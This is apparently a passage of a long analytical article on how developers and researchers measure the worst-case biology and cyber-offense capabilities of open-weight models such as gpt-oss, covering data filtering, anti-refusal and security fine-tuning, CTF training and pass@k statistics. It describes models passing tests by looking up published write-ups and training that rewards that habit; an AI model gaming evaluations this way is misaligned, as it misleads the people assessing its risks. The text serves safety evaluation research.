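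The team concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect, and suggested that an adversary might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The comparison is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second. If a fact appears in 40 documents, it still appears in about 20 after halving, and a large model may well learn it anyway. This reasoning does not apply to a fact that the filter removed completely, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of that filter. The two models may also differ in size, design and training in ways that hide an effect of the missing data. The team did not continue the pretraining of gpt-oss on biology text.

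*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of filtering more directly. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch. Each had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data without documents on dual-use biology. Because the models were otherwise similar, differences between them are much easier to attribute to the filter.

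The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The strictest version removed all of these documents, about 8% of the pretraining set. A milder version used a small language model to re-examine the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless, including ordinary science that shared some vocabulary with the hazardous material. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required, so the extra computing is unlikely to stop a large developer from doing it.

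O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The models scored low, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The team then fine-tuned the models on text related to biological threats to see whether the missing knowledge would return. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens. Models that had learned the material and then received safety training to suppress it resisted for less than a tenth as long.

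The result fits Che and colleagues' finding that unlearning had mostly suppressed a model's knowledge of biology without removing it. A model that was not trained on the material has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so further training has to teach it from the beginning. That takes more text and computing than recovery does, and an adversary may find suitable data harder to obtain than computing.

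Missing knowledge is therefore harder to restore than suppressed knowledge, but the experiment does not show how hard it would be for a capable adversary. The 300 million tokens equal only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. An adversary with the seven-figure budget assumed by OpenAI could train on far more.

The models were also small. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related biology that the filter left in. The unfiltered model answered only about 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had limited knowledge to lose. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of facts, so they do not show how filtering affects the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss was weakest.

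The findings from OpenAI and from O'Brien and colleagues are compatible, because halving the training data on a subject is different from removing it. Together they suggest that filtering protects a model only if the developer removes the relevant material thoroughly. OpenAI has not published how much text its hazard filter removed or how much it missed, so outsiders cannot tell which experiment is the better guide to gpt-oss.

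Even a thoroughly filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies with the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding safety training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material gave some further protection, but none of the defences they tested withstood every kind of attack, so they recommend filtering as one layer among several. In OpenAI's tests, browser access to documents raised biology scores more than the biology data did.

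## Training a model to use a browser and a terminal

Browsing helped gpt-oss in biology because the model could already search the web and make sense of what it found. Security exercises similarly require a model to enter commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer, and make sense of the results. In its worst-case study, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further with a browser for biology and with both a browser and a terminal for cybersecurity.

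### How a model works with a tool

Suppose the homework model from earlier needs the density of ethanol at 40°C. It writes some reasoning, then a search request, and reads the results. It opens a page that gives the density only at 20°C, so it searches again. Once it has the right figure, it does the calculation and writes its answer. Using a terminal works the same way, except that the model writes commands and reads whatever the computer prints, including error messages.

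Reinforcement learning can train this whole sequence from a single score at the end, so nobody has to mark the individual steps. Suppose the model attempts the density question ten times and gets it right six times. Training makes everything the model wrote in those six attempts, including its search requests, more likely, and everything it wrote in the other four less likely. This also reinforces any pointless searches in the successful attempts. Over many questions, though, pointless searches turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects tend to cancel out.

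Security exercises suit this method because software can check the result. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player must recover a hidden string, called the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system, so checking an answer only requires comparing two strings.

Reinforcement learning helps little when every attempt fails. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small model to imitate successful runs before starting reinforcement learning, so that it could already write valid requests and solve some exercises.

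### Having a tool and using it well

Giving a model a tool does not change its weights and takes little effort if the model already knows how to write requests. Training it to use the tool well is a separate step that takes more work.

Access to a tool does not always help, even when a model has been trained to use tools. OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to use tools before release and rated them on competitive programming problems, using a scale like the one for chess players. At the high reasoning level, a terminal raised the larger model's rating from 2463 to 2622 and the smaller model's from 2230 to 2516. At the low level, the terminal lowered the smaller model's rating from 1366 to 1251, possibly because the model spent too much of its short reasoning on operating the terminal.

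Further training can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow set of tasks. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), researchers trained a model on computer-generated challenges from 50 families of cryptographic algorithms. Training raised its pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, from 0.35 to 0.88 on challenges it had not seen. The model also learned to use its tools reliably, so the gain may reflect both better tool use and better cryptography.

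The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect the score. Normann and colleagues warn that if this software changes between training and testing, a model may fail because the interface is unfamiliar, even though it has the skill being tested.

### Looking up the answers

A model with a browser can also pass a test by finding the published answer. If an exam reuses a puzzle from an old contest and the winner has posted the solution online, the model can search for the puzzle's title and copy the solution. Its score is then very weak evidence of whether it can solve puzzles.

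CTF challenges are especially prone to this because players often publish step-by-step solutions, known as write-ups. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 8,361 write-ups. After removing the flags, they ran six models on 658 challenges with and without the write-ups. The models solved an average of 168 challenges without write-ups and 217 with them, although only 150 of the challenges had a matching write-up. Finding the original write-ups with a browser could inflate a model's score even more, because they may contain the flags.

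According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI tried to prevent cheating in its cybersecurity experiment by having o3 repeatedly search for websites with write-ups or source code for each challenge, then blocking every site o3 found. The team also blocked any page that contained the flag or the challenge's name, except where the name was a common security term. They saw no cheating through the browser.

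On two of the biology tests, OpenAI blocked some websites and also checked the transcripts, which record what the model searched for and read. An automated classifier flagged possible cheating, and people reviewed every flagged run. This check can catch a page that the list of blocked sites missed, but only if the classifier flags it.

Blocking can distort a score in either direction. If the blocklist misses a write-up, the model looks better than it is. A list that is too broad removes reference material that a real user would have, and since an attacker can read anything published about a target, strict blocking may understate how useful a browser would be in practice. Blocking also doesn't stop the model from using solutions it memorised during pretraining, and it may have memorised some here because the CTF challenges came from public competitions.

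The problem is worse if answers leak during training. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for looking them up, a habit that may be useless on a system with no published solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out a similar weakness in training on successful runs. Researchers typically keep a run if it produced the correct flag, without examining how the model got it, so a lucky guess would count as a good example. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues used write-ups to help models produce training runs, then removed the write-ups and checked a fifth of the runs by hand for traces of them. That check looks for leaked hints, so it can miss runs that succeeded by luck.

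### OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, which were either at high-school or college level or had no assigned level. For the final test, OpenAI used professional-level challenges that it had kept out of training.

The team used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, because a model that practises on the same 264 challenges for too long may keep improving on them while getting worse at others. This set was Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional competitions, minus a few that overlapped with the team's other sets. Because the team chose the stopping point using the Cybench scores, those scores may slightly overstate the model's ability. The team did not use the other professional challenges this way, so they are a fairer test.

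OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times to estimate pass@12, the probability that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The trained model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but Wallace and colleagues report that the difference was within the confidence intervals, so it may be due to chance. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The paper calls them 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. They also reflect only how much results vary between attempts at the same challenges, not how much the scores could have changed with a different selection of professional challenges.

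The test could also have missed some improvement, because it used only challenges harder than most of those in training. The model may have become much better at college-level challenges, but OpenAI could not test this fairly after training on them. Pass@12 also hides improvements in reliability. A model that solves a challenge on one attempt in three has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 12, so making it succeed on every attempt would barely change the score.

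OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model must chain several steps to reach a goal. It classed four as easy and one as medium. Every model, including o3 and the trained gpt-oss, scored zero on all five when working unaided.

These zeros are good evidence that the models could not complete such exercises reliably. OpenAI reports 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 for each range, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time. But the zeros don't show whether training helped, because if the original model completed two steps of a five-step exercise and the trained version completed four, both would score zero.

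OpenAI's two documents conflict on whether the models solved any scenarios when given a rough plan as a hint. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints led to some successes. In its model card, OpenAI writes that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released version. This could explain the conflict, but only if all the successes with hints came from the near-final version.

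If a model succeeds when given a plan, that would suggest it can carry out the steps but struggles to plan them, and a person with security experience could do the planning. Failure even with a plan would suggest a deeper weakness in carrying out the steps. Because the accounts conflict, it is unclear which was true of gpt-oss.

### Why the training added so little

Most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Wallace and colleagues explain that neither could help much in cybersecurity. The original model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove.

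Browsing also contributed little. According to a language model that classified the runs, the trained gpt-oss did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The paper does not specify whether the 4% is a share of all runs or only of those in which the model browsed. Browsing helped in roughly one in seven of the runs that used it if the figure covers all runs, and in about 1% of all runs if it covers only those with browsing.

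A CTF challenge usually contains most of what a player needs to solve it, and OpenAI had blocked the write-ups, the pages most likely to help with the rest. Reinforcement learning makes browsing more common only if runs with browsing succeed more often, and under these conditions browsing probably seldom helped. The low figures therefore apply to browsing under these test rules. An attacker researching a known weakness in widely used software might find a browser more useful.

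Most of the failures the team identified were in general agentic skill, the ability to complete long tasks using tools. The model managed its time badly, misunderstanding how long a command could run, waiting on slow commands, or giving up early and guessing the answer. It also had trouble operating its tools, dropped promising approaches too soon, and made too little use of hints on the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on security challenges did little to fix these failures, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agentic skills before release.

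The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not give the number of failures of each type, and the types are hard to tell apart. A player who spends an hour on a slow command may be managing time badly, or may not know enough about security to see that the command is pointless. Other research supports the view that knowledge alone is not enough. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a benchmark with more than 10,000 tasks, on which models' security knowledge did not translate into the ability to attack or defend systems.

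If Wallace and colleagues are right, a developer could make its next open model better at cyber operations by making it better at long tasks, without any security training. A low cyber score for one model would then be weak evidence that its successor will also score low.

The limited training data may also explain the small gain. The 264 challenges covered cryptography well but included no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. As in biology, the results do not show what more data would have achieved.

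The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, in case reinforcement learning was the wrong method. It ran a stronger internal model, a precursor to o3, on some of the training challenges and trained gpt-oss to imitate the successful runs, but the score did not improve. One possible reason was that the stronger model's writing style was unfamiliar to gpt-oss, so the team had gpt-oss reword each message and trained it on the new version, but that did not help either.

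Rewording a stronger model's runs changes their style but not the decisions in them. According to Normann and colleagues, imitating those decisions can fail because a capable model seldom makes basic mistakes, so its successful runs contain few examples of recovering from them. A weaker model still makes these mistakes but has had little training in how to recover. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model learns from its own attempts and their consequences.

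### Later studies of training on security exercises

Other researchers have trained open models on security exercises and found much larger gains, often through imitation alone. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Monash University and Amazon, generated its example runs without setting up any real exercises. One language model played the contestant, while another used a published write-up to simulate the terminal's responses. The same team's *CTF-Dojo* used real exercises and trained on only 486 successful runs, compared with 9,464 simulated ones in *Cyber-Zero*.

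In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a far larger model on tasks based on publicly reported software flaws. They tested it on CyberGym, in which a model receives a program's source code and a description of a real flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts only if it crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

Normann and colleagues worked on a narrower task, in which a model starts with a limited account on a Linux computer and has to gain full control of it. They ran each exercise ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt.

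| Study | Starting model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Imitation of simulated runs | 323 CTF challenges | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3, 32 billion | Imitation of real runs | The same 323 challenges | 22.0 | 31.9 |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Imitation | 12 Linux exercises | 40.8 | 79.2 |
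| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | The same 12 exercises | 40.8 | 93.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | Imitation | CyberGym | 29.6 | 58.1 |

Smaller models improved on the CTF challenges too. Cyber-Zero training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 13.3% to 23.2% and a 14-billion-parameter one from 20.1% to 29.1%. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost linearly with the number of training runs, up to the full set of 486, so more runs would probably have raised it further.

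The average over 323 challenges combines sets of very different difficulty. CTF-Dojo training let the 32-billion-parameter model solve about 32 more challenges, half of them from the high-school set. On Cybench, the professional-level set that OpenAI used for validation, its score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, an increase of only five challenges, from two to seven out of 40.

Some of the gain may also come from learning to operate the test software. In Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained for software engineering. It solved none of the challenges before the new training and 16.7% after it, while a general-purpose model of the same size went from 10.8% to 16.8%. A model trained to write software probably knew something about security, so its initial score of zero may reflect an unfamiliar interface.

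The results from Normann and colleagues show how well such training carries over to new exercises. They generated the training exercises by computer and removed from them every password, file location and program that appeared in the test, so the model could not succeed by memorising them. They also withheld one family of weaknesses from training, and the final model failed only on the test exercise from that family. It succeeded in 93.3% of runs overall, across 12 exercises with ten runs each. That means eight failures, so it must have solved the exercise from the withheld family in only two of ten runs.

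This small model came close to a leading closed one on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run with a limit of 20 turns. With a limit of five, it succeeded in 66.7% of runs and the trained model in 78.3%. Normann and colleagues rewarded their model for efficiency as well as success, which may explain why it did well under the tighter limit. The comparison is weak evidence about other security work, because the trained model failed most of the time even on a related exercise.

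Yang and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to a weak starting point, because their model already had 397 billion parameters and solved 29.6% of the tasks before training. After training, it beat two larger open models given the same scaffold and an hour per task, Kimi K2.7 (51.7%) and GLM 5.2 (43.3%). Part of its score depended on the scaffold condensing the record of earlier work when the model was about to run out of context. Without this, the trained model scored 52.1%, still 22.5 points more than the starting model.

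The trained model also outperformed GLM 5.2, the model whose runs it had imitated. This is possible because the team kept only the successful runs for training. The team had also given GLM 5.2 a written procedure for analysing flaws. With the procedure, GLM 5.2 solved 46.5% of tasks in 15 minutes, compared with 43.3% in an hour without it. GLM 5.2 had rarely explored a program systematically on its own, but did so in nearly every run with the procedure. Training taught the new model to follow the procedure without being given it.

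This fits OpenAI's observation that many failures come from how a model approaches a task, although here specialised training did correct the problem. Yang and colleagues trained on tasks much like the test tasks, whereas OpenAI tested gpt-oss on harder challenges than most of those it had practised on. The close match also makes it important to keep the training and test tasks separate, since both draw on flaws in real software that have already been fixed.

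## Voting, selection and repeated attempts

Having a model attempt the same task several times requires no change to its weights, no training data and little expertise. The user then needs a way to get one result from the attempts. Consensus@k takes the most frequent of k independent answers. In best-of-k selection, a judge, often the same model, picks one of k candidates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it reflects what a user can achieve only if someone can tell when an attempt has worked.

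### Voting

Suppose the homework model is right 60% of the time on a question with two options. If it answers three times independently, the majority is right when all three answers are right (21.6%) or exactly two are (43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. On a question it gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting favours the answer the model gives more often, whether or not it is correct. With 101 votes, accuracy rises to about 98% on the first question and falls to about 2% on the second.

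If a question has more than two options, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. A model that picks it 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong options will usually get the question right by voting.

The effect of voting on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test has ten two-way questions, and the model gets four of them right 90% of the time and the other six right 40% of the time. A single attempt scores 60% on average. Taking the most common of three answers also scores 60% on average, because the gains on the four easier questions cancel the losses on the other six. With a very large number of votes, the score falls to 40%, because the most common answer is right on only four questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling and find that a vote usually settles within a few dozen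 answers. After that, extra answers use more computing and change almost nothing.

Wallace and colleagues tested voting with gpt-oss on multiple-choice biology questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and its score did not improve as they added votes. The model may have given the same answer nearly every time, so voting changed little. Or voting may have helped on some questions and hurt on others, as in the example. The average score is consistent with either explanation.

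Voting seemed to help human experts on the tacit knowledge test, where their consensus score was 17 points above their 80th percentile. A single model's answers all come from the same weights, so they are more likely than separate experts' answers to repeat the same mistake. A vote among different models might therefore do better. Wallace and colleagues list combining models among the methods that could have raised their scores.

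### Selecting the best candidate

A judge can pick out a correct answer that appears in only one of five attempts, which a vote would usually discard. Suppose the homework model gets a hard question right 30% of the time and writes five independent answers. At least one will be right 83% of the time, so accuracy would rise to 83% with a perfect judge but stay at 30% with a judge that chose at random.

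Real judges fall somewhere in between, and their mistakes limit accuracy no matter how many candidates there are. A judge that accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, then picks at random among those it accepted, would choose a correct answer 64% of the time with five candidates. It could never exceed 68%, because a longer list contains more convincing wrong answers as well as more right ones. When the same model generates and judges the answers, the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right.

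In OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, gpt-oss proposed k possible tool requests at each step and then selected one. Wallace and colleagues report only minor gains. One likely reason is that the model had to choose a request before seeing what any of them would do. Selection also cannot help if every candidate follows the same poor plan.

The team also tried letting the model retry, in addition to selection and the supervised fine-tuning already described. It reports that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. For retries, the four-point figure can only apply to a limited number of attempts, because the team also estimated that hundreds of attempts would raise the score much further.

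Choosing among finished answers may work better than choosing the next command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models that could submit many answers to each task. In one condition, the models got no feedback on whether their answers were correct. The researchers normally gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, a language model acting as judge recovered much of the lost score on some tests.

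### Retrying until an attempt succeeds

To estimate pass@k, evaluators run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out how often a random choice of k runs would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, applied this formula to 12 runs of each security challenge. Suppose 2 of the 12 runs succeed and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 792 ways to choose 5 runs, and 252 of them include neither success. The estimate is 1 − 252/792, or 68%, compared with 17% for a single attempt.

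A simpler method puts the observed success rate, one in six, into 1 − (1−p)^k, which gives 60%. If attempts are independent, this estimate is too low on average, while the formula above is right on average. However, the formula above needs at least k runs, and it gives zero whenever no run succeeded. It then gives the same result for a task the model solves once in a thousand attempts as for one it can never solve.

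Repeated runs of the same tasks also give less information about a model's average success rate than the number of runs suggests. Bay and Yearick use a correction from survey research, where several people from one household give less information than the same number of unrelated people. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task, then n attempts are equivalent to n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 16 attempts are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than 10, so getting more information than that requires new tasks.

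The rise from 17% to 68% comes from allowing someone five attempts and a way of recognising success. The model has not become more skilled, since each attempt still succeeds 17% of the time.

Security work often provides such a check. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers usually know at once whether an attempt has worked, because success gives them access or information they didn't have before. Many other fields have no comparable check. If the homework model produces five explanations for a failed experiment, someone needs a laboratory or an expert to find the correct one, as with the biology data.

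This makes some large gains from retries hard to use. McFadyen and colleagues compared using a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing the same number among ten shorter ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over six closed models, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Test | Type of work | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
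| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks in a terminal | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67.3 | 70.1 |

The gains were largest on the medical conversations and the expert questions, where a real user would have no answer key, and small on the software tasks, where a user could run the code to check that it worked. Newer models also gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though that result is based on only 12 problems.

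### The estimate of 367 attempts

OpenAI's main cybersecurity scores already allowed for 12 attempts at each challenge. To see how far further retries could take gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to its results on professional-level challenges:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1−p)^(k^α))

The formula gives a percentage, where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how much each further attempt helps. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is below 1, extra attempts help less, as they would if the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

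Suppose each attempt has a success probability p of 0.1. With α at 1, the model needs 14 attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success. With α at 0.5, it needs 174, because only the square root of the number of attempts enters the calculation. The result is very sensitive to α, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the requirement to about 630 attempts.

The team estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. The appendix does not give the fitted values of p and α, so readers cannot see how sensitive this estimate is. The caption to the curve gives a different target, saying that 50%, which it describes as the level of professional humans, would take hundreds of attempts. By the team's formula, going from 50% to 75% at least doubles the number of attempts when α is 1 or less, so if 75% takes 367, 50% should take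 no more than 184.

The team calls the method naive, and 367 is best treated as a rough illustration because the formula uses a single success rate for all the challenges, although some are much harder than others. If a model solves half the challenges 19% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average success rate is 10%. Even if every attempt is independent, reaching 75% takes 69 attempts, rather than the 14 needed if every challenge had a 10% success rate, because after the first dozen or so most of the remaining failures are on the hard half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this pattern more generally, deriving slow, steadily diminishing gains from a spread of difficulty alone. A low α therefore does not prove that the model repeats its mistakes, although OpenAI's description of α implies that it does.

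The formula also assumes that the model will solve every challenge if given enough attempts. Some challenges may be beyond it, and if these make up more than a quarter of the set, no number of attempts will reach 75%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed a public dataset in which a different, older open-weight model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, attempted 140 programming contest problems 10,000 times each and never solved 87 of them.

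The estimate probably also extends far beyond the data. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times for its main results, and if the curve uses the same runs, 367 is 23 times as many attempts as the team observed. Singh and Singh prove that 16 runs per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any k above 16, even with an unlimited number of tasks, because a task the model solves once in 200 attempts can barely be distinguished in 16 runs from one it never solves, but after several hundred attempts the difference is large. They used the same public dataset to examine how precisely 16 runs per task would determine the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The highest share consistent with the results was 1.5 times the lowest for the most predictable combination of model and test, and more than 2,600 times the lowest for the least predictable.

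Suppose that gpt-oss leaves 60% of the challenges unsolved after 16 attempts, an invented figure. From that figure alone, the cautious bound in their paper implies that 367 attempts would solve between 40% and nearly all of the challenges. The lower figure applies if the model can never solve the rest, and the higher one if it has the same small chance on every challenge. The full pattern of successes would narrow the range, whereas fitting a curve would narrow it only by assuming the curve's shape.

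Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast the results of many attempts by estimating how success rates vary from task to task and using more of the available runs on the hardest tasks. On the data they tested, this was much more accurate than earlier methods. They criticise the common practice of fitting a line to average pass@k scores, because the points all come from the same runs, so their errors are related, and the points at low k mostly reflect the easier tasks. Their method still assumes a particular shape for the spread of difficulty across tasks. When Singh and Singh applied a forecast of this kind to one set of school mathematics problems, it underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

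OpenAI's figure would be too low if the model cannot solve some of the challenges. It would be too high for an adversary who did more than repeat the same attempt, for example by changing the instructions after each failure or giving the model a hint.

### When a failed attempt has consequences

Even if accurate, the figure of 367 would mean different things in different settings. Wei and colleagues, who also compare ways of using a fixed amount of computing, distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of earlier attempts. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can restore it after every failure and start again. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords does not allow this, because each failure changes the conditions for the next attempt and may alert the defenders. In their model, an attacker who can reset the setting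 is limited only by computing, while one who cannot gets a single attempt.

Wallace and colleagues similarly think that several hundred attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If each attempt on a live system carried a 1% chance of detection, an intruder would get through 14 attempts unnoticed about 87% of the time, and 367 attempts less than 3% of the time.

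Many real cases lie between these two. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to build a copy of the target and practise on it. Retries would then help with preparation, but the final attempt would still take place on the real system, which may differ from the copy. CTF challenges and cyber ranges can all be reset, so a pass@12 score measures performance when retries are possible. It is less informative about live systems, for which the success rate of a single attempt is more useful.

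### Giving a single attempt more time

Extra computation can also go into one long attempt, in which the model responds to its errors by trying something else. Evaluators limit the length of an attempt to keep tests affordable, usually by capping the number of tokens or turns. A turn is one exchange between the model and its tools.

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported tests that raised these limits, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models stopped making progress early, so a larger budget mostly added cost, but models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Like the scaffold in the CyberGym tests, AISI's software condensed the record of earlier work during each attempt.

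Success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. Each gain of that size takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

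At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, 367 attempts at one challenge would cost $3,670, less than 1% of the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed. Cost would therefore hardly limit repeated attempts at a task that can be reset.

Spending more on each attempt is not always the best use of a budget. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In a hypothetical example, $1 attempts succeed 1% of the time, $10 attempts 20% and $40 attempts 25%. The cost per success falls from $100 to $50, then rises to $160 because many of the longer runs continue after the model has made a mistake it cannot recover from. On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way as spending per attempt increased.

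Splitting a token budget across too many attempts can also prevent any of them from succeeding. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July 2026, describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would use the same total and, on this evidence, all fail. Across AISI's security tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

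The token limit also affects estimates of the best models' capabilities. AISI measures how long a security task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

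Performance had not levelled off in most of these tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 CTF challenges, though they used a generous definition of improvement that required a gain of only one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models showed no plateau on two cyber ranges. In later tests on The Last Ones, two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, while a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

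Larger budgets helped less in some other fields. On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and much larger budgets added only 0.3 points. Humanity's Last Exam gained 11.9 points beyond its usual budget. Repeated submissions on that test added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether its answer was right, but only 9.3 points without feedback. AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. This may be another reason why voting did not help gpt-oss in biology, although neither HealthBench nor Humanity's Last Exam measures laboratory troubleshooting.

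In the security tests, models also had help that a real attacker may not have. In AISI's CTF tests, the software signalled when the model had succeeded and did not penalise wrong submissions. The model could therefore keep trying, so the scores reflect persistence as well as skill, much as pass@k does.

It is unclear how much of this applies to gpt-oss, because AISI's published curves cover closed models. gpt-oss came out before the change that AISI dates to November 2025, and older models gained less from large budgets. But o3 is older still, and it was among the ten models that had not levelled off at 50 million tokens. An open-weight model released in 2026 may well resemble the newer closed models. AISI also expects large budgets to become more affordable as the price per token falls. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to choose a test budget that reflects what users can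 afford years after the release.

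## Why studies report such different gains

OpenAI's security training barely changed gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges. In the same year, Wei and colleagues, from Princeton, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine, reported improving another open model's results by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing. The results differ mostly because the two teams counted attempts differently and used challenges of different difficulty. The models' earlier training may also matter, but the evidence for that is weaker.

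### The Princeton experiment

Wei and colleagues asked how far an adversary could improve an AI agent with 8 hours of computing on an H100 processor and no outside help, such as a stronger model to imitate. The agent was Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, running in an existing scaffold for security challenges. They used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. They dropped 10 that did not work, used 54 for development and kept 36 for the final test. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test challenges in a single attempt.

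The team presents most of its results in charts, but it also reports how many challenges were left unsolved. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

- **More attempts.** The agent solved 58% of the challenges with one attempt each and 81% with ten.
- **Revised instructions.** The model rewrote its own instructions after each failure. Its score rose from 55% on the first attempt to 81% after ten.
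- **More turns per attempt.** Raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 took the single-attempt score from 48% to 58%. Gains stopped at 40 turns.
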